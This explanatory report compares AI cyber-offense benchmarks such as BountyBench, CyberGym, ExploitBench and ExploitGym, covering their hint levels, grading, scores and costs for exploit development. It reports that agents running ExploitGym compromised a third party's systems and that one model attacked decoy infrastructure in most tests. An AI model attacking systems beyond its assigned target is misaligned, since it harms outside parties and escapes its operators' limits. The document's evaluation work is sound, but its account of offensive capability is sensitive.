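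This is especially useful for access-control flaws. For example, one of the real vulnerabilities included in the benchmark lets a user of an AI developer platform delete another user's project. To grade an exploit by its effect, the builders would have to tell the agent which project to delete, which would give away part of the answer.

However, the method can miss real discoveries. If the agent exploits a flaw that the builders don't know about, its script will work on every patched copy and the grader will reject it. The grader also runs health checks, so the agent can still pass if its attack visibly disrupts the system, for instance by taking the server down. The grader could also wrongly count an unreliable script as a discovery if the script fails on a patched copy for an unrelated reason.

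### From no hint to the full report

BountyBench gives the agent one of four levels of information: no hint, the type of flaw from the CWE catalogue, the type plus the title of the bounty report, or the whole report. The task is called Exploit when the agent gets the whole report. Each agent had up to three attempts at a task and stopped after its first success, so the percentages below are equivalent to pass@3. Each agent's award is the total of the bounties for the flaws it found.

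| Agent | No hint (Detect) | Awards with no hint | Awards with flaw type | Full report (Exploit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI, o3-high | 12.5% | $3,720 | $6,630 | 47.5% |
| Claude Code | 5.0% | $1,350 | $2,700 | 57.5% |
| Codex CLI, o4-mini | 5.0% | $2,400 | $1,475 | 32.5% |
| Custom agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.0% | $1,025 | $3,575 | 67.5% |
| Custom agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.5% | $1,080 | $125 | 40.0% |
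| Custom agent, DeepSeek-R1 | 2.5% | $125 | $450 | 37.5% |
| Custom agent, GPT-4.1 | 0% | $0 | $2,400 | 55.0% |
| Custom agent, o3-high | 0% | $0 | $1,350 | 37.5% |

Eight agents and 40 tasks give 320 results at each level. Of these, 13 (4%) were successes without a hint and 150 (47%) with the full report.

This gap comes partly from what agents are given, not only from the difficulty of finding a flaw. In the Exploit task, the agent also gets the script that will judge its attack and any details the attack requires. The Detect prompt may also have lowered scores. It includes a warning that low-impact flaws don't count, but the grader accepts flaws that earned their discoverers as little as $40, so an agent that followed the warning might have ignored a flaw that would have passed.

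The scaffold also made a large difference. OpenAI's o3-high found five flaws when run in Codex CLI, the company's coding agent, but none when run in the custom agent, which cost about three times as much to run. The custom agent could call the model only 50 times and give it only 8,192 tokens (pieces of text) at once, while Codex CLI had no such limits. These limits partly explain why the custom agent found nothing. Codex CLI was held back by refusals, which occurred 14.1% of the time with o3-high and 11.2% with o4-mini.

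Hints about the type of flaw roughly doubled the eight agents' total awards, from $9,700 to $18,705. Two agents earned less with the hint, but their totals depend on one or two flaws each, so the drop could easily be luck. Once the agents also had the report's title, all eight had success rates clearly above zero.

Zhang and colleagues estimated the uncertainty by recalculating each score on 10,000 resampled benchmarks, drawn at random with repeats from the same systems and flaws. Without a hint, only Codex CLI with o3-high had a 95% interval that excluded zero. Five of the other agents also found flaws, so an interval that includes zero doesn't mean an agent can't find any. If we ignore the grouping of flaws by system, about 13% of the resampled benchmarks would include neither of the tasks solved by an agent with two successes in 40, which is why its interval reaches zero. For an agent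 with five successes, about 0.5% would include none of the tasks it solved.

One title gave away far more than the rest because it contained the flaw's CVE number, which Claude Code used to fetch the software maker's page about the flaw. The grader counted the attempt as a success. A reader who saw only the score for that level would not know that one of the 40 hints had led the agent to a full description.

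Agents also mentioned CVE numbers without looking them up. Zhang and colleagues found 192 Detect runs, across the hint levels, in which an agent mentioned at least one. The agent named the right number in 49 of these runs, but only three of the 49 succeeded, all on the flaw whose title included the number. The models may have remembered that a program had a certain CVE entry, but this rarely seems to have helped them exploit the flaw.

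### CyberGym's four levels

The vulnerabilities in CyberGym come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that fuzzes open-source programs by feeding them huge numbers of random or altered inputs until something goes wrong. The programs run with sanitizers, checks that stop a program and print a crash report when it misuses memory. The agent must write an input file that triggers such a crash.

Wang and colleagues defined four levels:

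- Level 0 provides only the vulnerable source code.
- Level 1 adds a description of the flaw.
- Level 2 adds a crash trace, which lists the functions that were running when the program crashed.
- Level 3 adds the patch and the patched source code.

In CyberGym, an agent reproduces the flaw if its file crashes the vulnerable version but not the patched one. Triggering a crash is much easier than taking control of a machine, so a success isn't the kind of full exploit an attacker would want.

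GPT-4.1, running in the OpenHands scaffold, reproduced 3.5% of the flaws at level 0 and 9.4% at level 1. The crash trace and the patch each raised the score substantially.

The level 0 score is hard to interpret because the task and the grading don't match. The agent may look for any flaw and is told to stop once it causes a crash. But if the crash comes from a different flaw than the intended one, the file will usually crash the patched version too, so it doesn't count as a reproduction. Wang and colleagues record such crashes separately, and GPT-4.1 caused slightly more of them at level 0 than at level 1. Part of the drop from 9.4% to 3.5% therefore comes from runs in which the agent found a different flaw.

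Wang and colleagues made level 1 the main test partly because open-ended searches are expensive to measure. Their results depend heavily on chance, and fuzzing researchers recommend 30 runs of 24 hours each. Few people could afford to do that with an AI agent on 1,507 tasks.

### The headline scores are for level 1

In the first version of the CyberGym paper, the best score was 11.9%, by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Sonnet 4 then reached 17.9% in a single trial, according to *when ai agents learn to hunt* (2026), an anonymous blog post. GPT-5 with extended reasoning got 22.0%, but only on a subset of 300 tasks.

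By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had a pass@1 of 83.1% on all 1,507 CyberGym tasks. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) warns against comparing this directly with GPT-5's 22.0%, because GPT-5 was tested on a subset of 300 tasks. But the choice of tasks couldn't explain much of the 61-percentage-point improvement.

All of these scores are for level 1, so none is a zero-day result. The same is true of the scores that the wiki page *CyberGym Benchmark* lists for Claude Opus 4.6 (66.6%) and Microsoft's MDASH (88.45%), a system that combines several models and specialised agents. The wiki credits MDASH's scaffold with its five-point lead over Mythos Preview, but the lead could also come from MDASH's use of several models or from a difference in the number of tries. Scores on the official leaderboard, kept by Wang and colleagues, are even harder to compare because a task counts as solved if any trial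 succeeds, and entries can differ in their number of trials.

Several companies now report scores above 90%, according to *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, an August 2026 post by the security company depthfirst. depthfirst argues that the difference between 90% and 95% may have little to do with skill, since some of the remaining tasks have descriptions that don't match the patch or the recorded crash. Wang and colleagues' own audit supports this. Of the 150 descriptions they checked that had passed their filters, six lacked the information needed to locate the flaw. If that 4% holds for the whole benchmark, about 60 tasks have inadequate descriptions.

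Even the same model can get different scores at the same level. GPT-4.1 scored 11.6% on all 1,507 tasks in Inspect Evals' *CyberGym*, the UK AI Security Institute's version of the test, compared with 9.4% in the original paper, a difference of about 33 flaws. The institute's agent had no internet access but started with some security tools. An earlier release of the institute's code had tested the wrong file, which invalidated its results.

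Vals AI has since run a similar crash test on newer flaws. GLM 5.3 Flash scored 68%, ahead of two much more expensive models, Claude Opus 5.5 at 55% and GPT-6 Astra at 41%. The listed time was about four minutes for GPT-6 Astra and 36 for GLM 5.3 Flash, so GPT-6 Astra may have refused or given up on many tasks. If so, its score is a poor measure of what it could do.

### Scores without a description

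*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), a successor to CyberGym from the same Berkeley research group, provides the best recent evidence on what agents can do without a description of the vulnerability. It has 920 tasks from 139 projects. In the end-to-end setting, the agent gets only the code and the tools to build it. It must cause a crash, then write a patch that stops the crash and passes the project's own tests. In the patch-only setting, the agent starts with a file that causes the crash and the resulting crash report.

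Each run had a 90-minute limit. Runs also had a $10 limit, except those in the row marked "no cost cap". The last three columns are for the end-to-end setting.

| Model | Patch-only | Caused a crash | Fixed some flaw | Fixed the intended flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1% | 67.9% | 65.9% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0% | 47.4% | 43.8% | 20.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.1% | 39.7% | 37.9% | 15.7% |
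| Claude Opus 4.6, no cost cap | 85.8% | 66.3% | 62.6% | 26.2% |

More than half of the successful end-to-end runs fixed a flaw other than the intended one. Without a description, GPT-5.4 succeeded 66% of the time if any flaw counts, but 22% if only the intended one does. The projects have a median of about 613,000 lines of code, so they probably contain many other flaws for an agent to find.

Shi and colleagues also found that when an agent failed a task and started over from scratch, it overwhelmingly failed again, because it tended to repeat its mistakes. This suggests that pass@2 would be only slightly higher than pass@1. When a new run began with a summary of the failed run and an explanation of what went wrong, Claude Opus 4.5's success rate rose from 34.1% to 41.2%, a gain from feedback that pass@k doesn't measure.

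Shi and colleagues describe a typical successful run as starting with the agent picking keywords out of the vulnerability description, but agents in the end-to-end setting aren't supposed to have one. The passage may have come from work on another setting. If some end-to-end agents did see descriptions, the scores are too high.

### What a curve shows that one score hides

Plotting an agent's score against the amount of information it gets can show where it struggles. The three BountyBench agents that scored 5% on Detect look identical in a zero-day test, but with the full report they exploited 13, 23 and 27 of the 40 flaws. The agent that exploited 27 is evidently good at carrying out attacks and bad at finding flaws, so getting modestly better at finding them, or receiving a tip from somebody else, could make it much more dangerous. The agent that exploited 13 would need to improve at both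 finding and exploiting flaws.

A curve of scores across information levels also stays useful for longer than a single score. The BountyBench agents were almost tied without a hint, because nearly all of them failed, and they differed only when given more information. CyberGym now has the opposite problem. Its top scores at level 1 are bunched together, and level 0, which gives agents less information, would separate the systems better. depthfirst complains that companies mostly still publish level 1 results.

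An attacker could reproduce some points on the curve without inside knowledge. Zhang and colleagues note that the CWE catalogue has fewer than 1,000 types of flaw, so an attacker could try each one as a hint. Running Codex CLI with o3-high on the 40 tasks at that hint level cost about $98, or between $0.81 and $2.44 per attempt, depending on how many of its three attempts the agent used. Trying 1,000 types on one program would therefore cost roughly $800 to $2,400, and trying only the common types would cost less. However, nearly all of those hints would be wrong, and BountyBench tested only correct ones, so it doesn't show how much time an agent would waste on wrong hints or how many false alarms it would raise.

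The main limit of such a curve is that the same level can give the agent very different amounts of information on different tasks. In BountyBench, "XML entity expansion" is a fairly precise guide to what to look for, while "improper input validation", the listed type for four of the flaws, could describe a problem almost anywhere in a program. CyberGym's descriptions have a median length of 24 words, but the longest has 158. Some name the vulnerable function and the exact condition that triggers the crash. Crash traces also vary in usefulness, because a program may crash far from the mistake that caused it.

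The levels are ordered by how much the agent is told, but the distances between them are unknown. If an agent gains 20 points from a flaw's type and 10 from the title, types are not necessarily twice as useful as titles in general. A benchmark with vaguer types and more detailed titles could reverse the result with the same agent.

As in the 2024 test, the selection also favoured well-described flaws. Wang and colleagues discarded a flaw if the original developers' notes on it were uninformative, for example if they said only that the developers had fixed an illegal memory access.

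### Where the tasks came from

BountyBench's dollar values are bounty awards. An award shows that an organisation considered a flaw worth paying for, which keeps trivial flaws out of the benchmark. But the size of the award depends on the organisation's budget as well as on the flaw. It doesn't measure how much a criminal could make or a victim would lose, although results given in dollars can sound like estimates of profit or economic damage.

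The totals also depend heavily on a few large awards. The largest is $30,485, but all eight agents together earned only $9,700 on Detect without a hint, so none of them found that flaw. One lucky success there would have put any agent far ahead of the rest. The $9,700 total also counts a flaw once for each agent that found it. Counting each flaw only once gives $5,825.

Each of the 40 flaws had to be in open-source software and have a public bounty report, and the researchers had to be able to reproduce it, which could take tens of hours. Software whose makers don't pay bounties, like the invented hotel system, could not be selected. These criteria produced an unusual mix in which about 15 of the 25 systems are tools for AI, machine learning or data science. Those tools account for 30 of the 40 flaws, so an agent that is especially good at attacking AI tools would score better on BountyBench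 than it would on ordinary business software.

CyberGym has nearly 38 times as many tasks as BountyBench, so chance affects its scores much less. If the tasks were independent random draws, a score of 50% would have a 95% margin of error of about 15 percentage points on BountyBench and 2.5 points on CyberGym. These margins apply only to the population the tasks came from, and adding more tasks from the same source would not make that source more typical.

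CyberGym draws its tasks from open-source projects that Google's fuzzing service tests, most of them written in C or C++. Three projects supply 260 of the 1,507 tasks. A fuzzer found each flaw, and each causes a detectable crash, almost always through misuse of memory. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that flaws found by fuzzing may differ from those people find by reading code.

Shi and colleagues selected projects for CyberGym-E2E partly by having an AI agent build each one and find its tests. They dropped the projects where the agent failed, which cut the candidates from about 1,200 to 800. This probably makes the benchmark easier for the agents it tests, because an AI agent can at least get every remaining project running.

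Neither CyberGym nor its successor covers SQL injection or missing permission checks, because these don't normally cause the kind of crash that a sanitizer detects. Both of the hotel system's flaws would therefore be out of scope, no matter how many tasks the benchmarks included.

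## ExploitBench and ExploitGym: what counts as an exploit, and on what budget

CyberGym gives credit for a crash, which is much less than an attacker usually needs. Two benchmarks from May 2026 test whether agents can turn a flaw into a working attack. ExploitBench uses 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. ExploitGym draws on 898 flaws across ordinary programs, V8, and the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system.

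ExploitBench gives agents the patch for each flaw, and ExploitGym gives them an input that triggers it, so neither is a zero-day test. They are still relevant to zero-day claims because an agent that finds an unknown flaw must then turn it into an attack, and both benchmarks measure that second step separately. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did best on both when they came out, with 18 of 41 flaws (44%) on ExploitBench and 157 of 898 (17.5%) on ExploitGym.

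### Sixteen flags

In *ExploitBench*, Lee and Brumley (2026) argue that exploitation proceeds in stages, and that a single pass-or-fail score doesn't show where an agent got stuck. They divide these stages into 16 capability flags, each recording one thing the agent managed to do. One of the hardest steps is escaping the cage, the region of memory to which V8 confines a web page's objects.

| Tier | Flags | What the agent has shown |
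|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | Its program runs the code that the patch changed |
| 4 | 3 | Its program triggers the flaw, for example by crashing only the unpatched version |
| 3 | 4 | It can locate, forge, read or alter data inside the cage |
| 2 | 5 | It can find addresses, or read or alter memory, outside the cage |
| 1 | 2 | It can redirect the engine or run code of its own choosing |

The agent gets the flaw's identifier, a short description, the patch, the source code and instructions for using the grader, but not a working exploit. Many of the patches include a test that triggers the flaw, so the lower tiers partly test whether the agent can read the patch. Every model reached tier 5 on at least 38 of the 41 flaws.

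The prompt also tells the agent to ignore any prior knowledge it may have of the flaw. This instruction may discourage guessing, but it can't remove what the model learned in training.

### Why the graders use random challenges

ExploitBench makes an agent demonstrate each capability, because the agent may claim one it doesn't have, either by mistake or to cheat. To test whether an agent can read memory outside the cage, for example, the grader puts a random number there, which the agent's program must return. The grader runs three rounds, each with a new number and memory layout, and awards the flag only if the program succeeds in all three. In a similar test for running arbitrary code, the agent's code must put a random string in a place that ordinary JavaScript can't reach.

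This stops an agent from earning credit by finding an address once and copying it into its program. Lee and Brumley audited 615 runs and found 429 programs with fixed addresses, none of which earned credit. A memorised exploit that relies on fixed addresses would fail for the same reason. But a model that remembers the general method from a public write-up could still apply it, and Lee and Brumley don't claim to have ruled this out.

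Requiring three successes out of three also denies credit to unreliable exploits, even though an attacker who can try repeatedly might accept one that works a third of the time.

### Code execution on 18 of 41 flaws

Lee and Brumley ran each of nine models three times on each flaw, with up to 300 turns per run. A turn is one round of thinking followed by tool use. In the main set-up, all the models used the same simple scaffold. For each kind of flag, the table gives the number of flaws, out of 41, on which a model earned at least one such flag in any of its three runs.

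| Model | Triggered the flaw | Inside the cage | Outside the cage | Ran arbitrary code | Mean cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 | $204 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 | $51 |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex CLI | 31 | 20 | 1 | 1 | $10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 | $28 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 | $30 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $0.81 |

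Mythos Preview was not publicly available. Of the eight models that were, only GPT-5.5 ran arbitrary code. It did so on one flaw, and only in Codex CLI, its developer's coding tool. Lee and Brumley didn't test any other model in its developer's tool, so the others might also have done better in theirs.

The graded scores separate models that would tie on a pass-or-fail test. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 both scored zero on code execution, but Gemini gained some control inside the cage on 16 flaws, while Haiku rarely even triggered the flaw.

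Bugcrowd, a security company where Brumley also works, summarizes the results differently from the paper. It says GPT-5.5 achieved code execution on two flaws and bypassed V8's sandbox about half the time. In the paper, GPT-5.5 escaped the sandbox on only one or two flaws, depending on the set-up. Bugcrowd may have confused the two tiers, since "about half" would fit the 20 flaws on which GPT-5.5 gained control inside the sandbox in Codex CLI.

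The accounts also differ on who ran the tests. The paper says that its authors ran all the experiments and that Anthropic only provided credits. But Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), who work at Anthropic, write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic ran all the Claude models and sent the transcripts to the benchmark's authors, who verified the results.

### How a union of runs differs from pass@3

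Lee and Brumley call their headline metric a best-of-three union, which counts a flag for a given flaw if the agent earned it in any of the three runs. For a single flag, this is the same as pass@3, so Mythos Preview's pass@3 for code execution is 44%.

The union and pass@3 differ when someone adds up several flags. Suppose an agent learns to read memory outside the cage in its first run and to alter it in its second, but never does both in one run. The union would include both flags, but pass@3 for the outcome "can read and alter memory outside the cage" would be zero. The union can therefore be higher than the score of the best single run, even though it is described as "best of three". A single run's total is also a kind of union, because the agent can submit as many programs as it likes and keeps every flag that any of them earned.

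A union also grows with the number of runs. Mythos Preview used 18 flaws to run arbitrary code in its three ordinary runs, and 16 in three further runs with coaching. Cheng and colleagues pooled all six runs and counted 21 distinct flaws. For the 18 flaws from the ordinary runs, the median was two successes in three runs. If the mean is close to that, the model's pass@1 in those runs was about 29%.

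The public leaderboard uses a different metric, the average share of flags an agent earns per run, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks benchmarks. AppSec Adventures' *ExploitBench* (2026) gives Mythos Preview's averages on 18 May as 9.55 of 16 flags (about 60%) without coaching and 9.90 (about 62%) with it. The same set of runs therefore scored 44% on one metric and 60% on the other. Coaching raised the average number of flags but lowered the number of flaws on which the model ran arbitrary code.

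### ExploitGym's rule for success

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) extends CyberGym, which some of the same researchers worked on. Of its 898 tasks, 520 involve ordinary programs, 185 V8 and 193 the Linux kernel. The agent gets the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but not the patch.

To succeed, the agent must first capture a freshly generated secret string that it can read only by running code with privileges it shouldn't have. Another AI agent then reads the transcript and judges whether the first agent used the intended flaw. Each model made one attempt per task, with a two-hour limit and standard defences switched off.

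The developers' safety filters were off too. OpenAI's filters blocked all of GPT-5.5's attempts under the default prompt when Wang and colleagues turned them back on. The scores therefore measure the models' capabilities and are weak evidence of what an ordinary customer could get them to do.

The last two columns of the table are derived from the averages that Wang and colleagues published. A call is one request from the scaffold to the model.

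| Model | Captured the secret | Used the intended flaw | Mean minutes per task | Calls per minute | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 102 | 2.8 | Not given |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 70 | 5.4 | $260 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 104 | 4.3 | $420 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 67 | 4.3 | $1,300 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 76 | 2.3 | $670 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 14 | 3.8 | $440 |
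| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 118 | 2.1 | $1,430 |

Mythos Preview leads GPT-5.5 by 37 tasks if the exploit must use the intended flaw, but by only 16 if every captured secret counts. The strict count is more useful to a company that wants to know how serious a particular flaw is, though an attacker wouldn't care which flaw worked.

The captures that the judge rejected are the part of ExploitGym closest to the zero-day setting, because the agents used flaws that nobody had described to them. Usually the agent came across a more powerful flaw near the intended one. In a few cases, it decided that the intended flaw was useless and searched the program for others. Some of these finds may not have been real discoveries, because the software was old and the models' training data could have described its other flaws.

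Some of the 898 tasks may be impossible. Wang and colleagues don't have a working exploit for every flaw, and not every flaw that crashes a program lets an attacker run code. Mythos Preview solved 17.5% of all the tasks, so its success rate on the achievable ones is at least that high.

The researchers then switched the defences on and reran the tasks that each model had solved. Mythos Preview's successes fell from 157 to 45, GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21 and GPT-5.4's from 54 to 3. The other models solved none.

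The two benchmarks can be roughly compared on V8 with its defences on. Mythos Preview ran arbitrary code on 44% of the V8 flaws in ExploitBench, but on only 17 of the 185 in ExploitGym (9%). In ExploitBench, it had the patch and three runs per flaw instead of one. The choice of flaws probably matters at least as much. ExploitBench took its flaws from a public tracker of V8 exploits, while many of ExploitGym's came from automated fuzzing, and Wang and colleagues found that fuzzer-discovered flaws were harder to exploit than those reported by people.

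### Are ExploitBench's criticisms of ExploitGym fair?

ExploitGym counts a success only if a program confirms that the agent captured the secret. An AI judge then decides only which flaw the agent used. Lee and Brumley object to the use of this judge, but their introduction describes ExploitGym's outcome as "measured by LLM-as-a-judge", which leaves out the program's check.

Wang and colleagues also tested their judges. Two of the researchers labelled a sample of transcripts by hand and dropped one unclear case, leaving 58. A judge based on GPT-5.5 matched their labels on all 58, and one based on Claude Opus 4.6 matched on 56. In both of its mistakes, the Claude judge accepted an exploit of an unrelated flaw. For most models, the researchers used both judges and settled disagreements themselves.

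Only the Claude judge checked the runs that Anthropic carried out, including those of Mythos Preview, so the highest score in the paper depends on the more lenient judge. The effect is probably small, because the Claude judge wrongly accepted two of the 28 unrelated exploits in the sample, and at that rate about five of Mythos Preview's 157 successes would be false.

ExploitBench's graders have the advantage of giving the same verdict each time they grade the same submission, but they don't seem to settle the judge's question of whether the agent used the intended flaw. As Lee and Brumley describe them, the graders compare the patched and unpatched versions of V8 only for the flags in tier 4. For the higher tiers, they check what the agent's program can do to the unpatched version, so an agent could apparently get full credit for exploiting a different flaw in that version. This could matter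 because Mythos Preview used unintended flaws to capture about 30% of its secrets on ExploitGym.

Another reason to have a person or an automated reviewer read the transcripts is that an agent could obtain the secret by attacking the surrounding infrastructure instead of the target, and still pass a check of the secret alone. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) mentions an incident in which agents running ExploitGym compromised a third party's systems. OpenAI then built decoys into the hardest tasks to see whether a model would attack the infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its safeguards off, went for the decoys in 56% of the tests.

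Lee and Brumley's other objection is to ExploitGym's two-hour limit, to which they attribute the roughly eightfold variation in the number of turns between models. The objection is valid, but the limit's effect is much smaller than eightfold. The range is correct, from 54 calls per task for Claude Opus 4.7 to 444 for GPT-5.4. But Opus 4.7 stopped after 14 minutes on average, often because it had decided that the flaw wasn't exploitable, so the limit had little effect on its number of calls. Calls per minute, which vary by a factor of 2.6, are a better measure of how a time limit affects a model.

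### Time, turns or money

A time limit favours models that respond quickly. At the speeds in the table above, two hours allows about 645 calls to GPT-5.5 but only 250 to GLM-5.1. Speed also depends on how busy the developer's servers are. On ExploitBench, which has no time limit, Gemini 3.1 Pro took almost four hours on average just to reach the faulty code, while Claude Haiku 4.5 took less than three minutes.

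A short time limit also hides more of a strong model's ability than a weaker one's. When Wang and colleagues allowed six hours per task, Claude Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes, but Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks well after two hours. They acknowledge that the two-hour limit understates its ability. When Mythos Preview got outside the cage on ExploitBench, it took a little over two hours on average to do so.

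A turn limit favours models that reason at length and do a lot in each turn over those that work in many small steps. Lee and Brumley chose a limit of 300 turns because they consider a turn to be the same unit of effort for every model. Turns are not quite equivalent, though, because the models' output per turn varied about threefold and the prompt encourages agents to issue several commands in one turn.

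It also doesn't account for price. An average run cost $0.77 with MiniMax M2.7, the cheapest model, and $204 with Mythos Preview. Lee and Brumley rejected a spending limit because it would penalise a model for its developer's prices. This makes sense if the aim is to measure skill, but an attacker has to pay those prices.

At $204 per run, Mythos Preview's 123 runs cost about $25,000, or $1,400 for each of the 18 flaws on which it ran arbitrary code. For comparison, Google pays $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for such a flaw against the current version of V8. The same $25,000 would have paid for about 60 runs per flaw with GPT-5.5 in Codex CLI, instead of three. Lee and Brumley doubt that a bigger budget would help the public models much, because the failed runs had not generally used up their turns. This suggests that allowing more turns per run would not help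 much, but many new runs might still produce a few more successes.

A spending limit favours cheap models and models that stop early. Claude Opus 4.7 solved fewer than half as many ExploitGym tasks as Opus 4.6, but its cost per success was a third as high because it spent so little on the tasks it failed. Stopping early is sometimes the right choice if some tasks are impossible.

The cost of running a given model also depends on how requests are sent. Lee and Brumley halved their costs, without changing the scores, by sending requests directly to the models' developers instead of through an intermediary that didn't reuse earlier computations.

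### The same model in different scaffolds

In ExploitBench's second set-up, the scaffold coaches the agent by sending it a message when it hasn't submitted anything for 50 turns, when it has used three-quarters of its turns, and when it tries to stop early. With coaching, GPT-5.5 gained control inside the cage on 22 flaws instead of 13. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to eight, partly because technical failures ended more of its runs early.

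GPT-5.5 also improved in Codex CLI, from 13 flaws to 20, at a fifth of the cost. At this tier, then, the choice of scaffold can matter as much as the choice between GPT-5.5 and Gemini. It matters much less at the top tier, where Codex CLI added one flaw to GPT-5.5's total and Mythos Preview was ahead by 17 or 18.

ExploitGym ran each model in a coding tool, usually its developer's own, and GPT-5.5 came much closer to Mythos Preview than on ExploitBench. It even did better on the Linux kernel, with 22 successes to 12. The scaffold is one explanation for the smaller gap, and another is that the defences were off. On ExploitGym's V8 tasks, Mythos Preview led by 38 to 27 without the defences and by 17 to 3 with them, so much of its lead on ExploitBench probably comes from being better at getting past defences.

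Cheng and colleagues write that all models on ExploitGym received identical prompts, but according to Wang and colleagues, Mythos Preview had an additional file of instructions.

*Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, September 2026) offers a more controlled comparison of scaffolds. It tests Claude Sonnet 4.6 in two coding tools, Claude Code and OpenCode, with the same prompts, tasks and limits. Out of 70 matched results, Claude Code had 31 successes and OpenCode had 20. Claude Code's lead came entirely from the Linux tasks, where it had 26 successes to OpenCode's 14. On Windows, OpenCode had six successes and Claude Code had five.

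The limit on tool calls may have contributed. On ten Linux tasks that only Claude Code solved, OpenCode made about twice as many calls and reached the limit on six, while Claude Code never reached it. A call limit can therefore favour a scaffold that makes fewer calls, even when the model is the same.

### Crashing a kernel and controlling it

Jang and colleagues' benchmark, KEX-bench, has 45 tasks, 25 for Linux and 20 for Windows, based on 40 known flaws. Each task requires one specific capability, such as writing a chosen value to a chosen address in the kernel's memory. As on ExploitBench, a program checks the result against random targets. The agent gets a description of the flaw and the patch, and in an easier version it also gets a program that triggers the flaw. It can make up to 200 tool calls on Linux and 300 on Windows.

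The best combination, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, solved 14 of the 25 Linux tasks and one of the 20 Windows tasks without the triggering program. With the program, it solved 23 Linux tasks and eight Windows tasks. Although the study came out four months after ExploitBench and ExploitGym, it didn't include Mythos Preview or any of its successors, so it didn't measure what the best models of September 2026 could do.

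The scores depend heavily on what counts as success. Without the triggering program, Opus 4.6 caused a confirmed fault on 21 of the Linux tasks and GPT-5.4 did so on 17. If a fault were enough, they would score 84% and 68%. They scored 56% and 20% on the required capability, so GPT-5.4 trailed Opus 4.6 by much more at controlling the kernel than at crashing it.

Jang and colleagues also measured how much scores vary between runs, which ExploitGym's single attempts can't show. They ran GPT-5.4 five more times with the triggering programs. On Linux, it solved between 8 and 13 of the 25 tasks per run, for a pass@1 of 40.8%, and solved 21 at least once, for a pass@5 of 84%. On Windows, pass@1 was 24% and pass@5 was 35%. Extra attempts helped much less there because the model kept solving the same seven tasks.

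### The scores in September 2026

OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra gives the following scores for both benchmarks. The last column shows scores on a new set of 20 serious V8 flaws from June to August 2026. OpenAI built this set because older flaws might have been in the models' training data. The scores for Fable come from Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards.

| Model | ExploitBench | ExploitGym | Recent V8 flaws |
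|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 42.4% | 39.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 30.3% | 5.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Not given | 30.4% | Not given |
| Claude Fable 5 | Not given | 28.4% | Not given |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 22.0% | Not given |

The best result on ExploitBench thus rose from 18 flaws to a perfect score in less than four months. OpenAI doesn't specify which metric it used. GPT-5.6 Sol's 78.5% can't be the share of flaws on which it ran arbitrary code, because 32 of 41 is 78.0% and 33 of 41 is 80.5%. It may be the average share of flags, as on the leaderboard. On either metric, GPT-6 Astra's 100% means that it ran arbitrary code on all 41 flaws.

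The ExploitGym scores are not directly comparable with those from May because the time limits differed. Mythos Preview had two hours per task in its main test, while OpenAI tested its own two models without even the later six-hour limit. OpenAI says these models are fast enough that removing the limit makes little difference.

GPT-6 Astra may have fallen from 100% to 39% on the recent flaws because it had memorised the old ones, but differences between the tests could also explain the drop. ExploitBench's flaws came from a tracker of exploits, while OpenAI warns that some of the new ones may be impossible to exploit under its rules. The new test also requires the exploit to work in official releases of Chrome. And the new scores appear to be averages over many runs, since 39.0% and 5.5% of 20 flaws aren't whole numbers, so a model gets no extra credit for succeeding once in several tries.

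OpenAI attributes GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 5.5% to the 300-turn limit, which it kept from ExploitBench. The model scored 11.5% with fewer limits and similar settings. If OpenAI is right, the turn limit, which Lee and Brumley chose for fairness, roughly halved the model's score.

Cheng and colleagues compare ExploitBench's highest tier to controlling one browser tab, so even a perfect score doesn't show that a model can take over a computer. An attacker would still have to break out of the browser. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra broke out of a hardened browser in a separate test by experts. The outside evaluator Irregular found in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model could exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but did not see it succeed against fully hardened ones.

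While working on the 20 recent flaws, in a test meant to cover known vulnerabilities, GPT-6 Astra also found and exploited two that nobody had known about. These were zero-days in the usual security sense, and OpenAI is reporting them to the software's maintainers.

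## Tests on current software and on a simulated company network

GPT-6 Astra found its two new V8 flaws by accident. Other tests in 2026 deliberately gave agents targets with no prepared answer: a simulated company network with no planted way in, and current software whose flaws were unknown or only just public. These tests are much closer to what a real attacker does, but they often don't produce a success rate.

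### Zero Energy

A cyber range is a simulated network that an agent has to attack from start to finish. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports results from the institute's hardest range so far. Zero Energy imitates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI planted a weak route in earlier ranges, but not in this one. It spent five months designing, building and securing the network, with help from the security firm SpecterOps and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre.

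The agents' only objective was to gain administrative control of the Windows machines in the company's research domain. They had to prove it by recovering a protected credential, which made success easy to check (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*).

| Model | Completed runs | Successes | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
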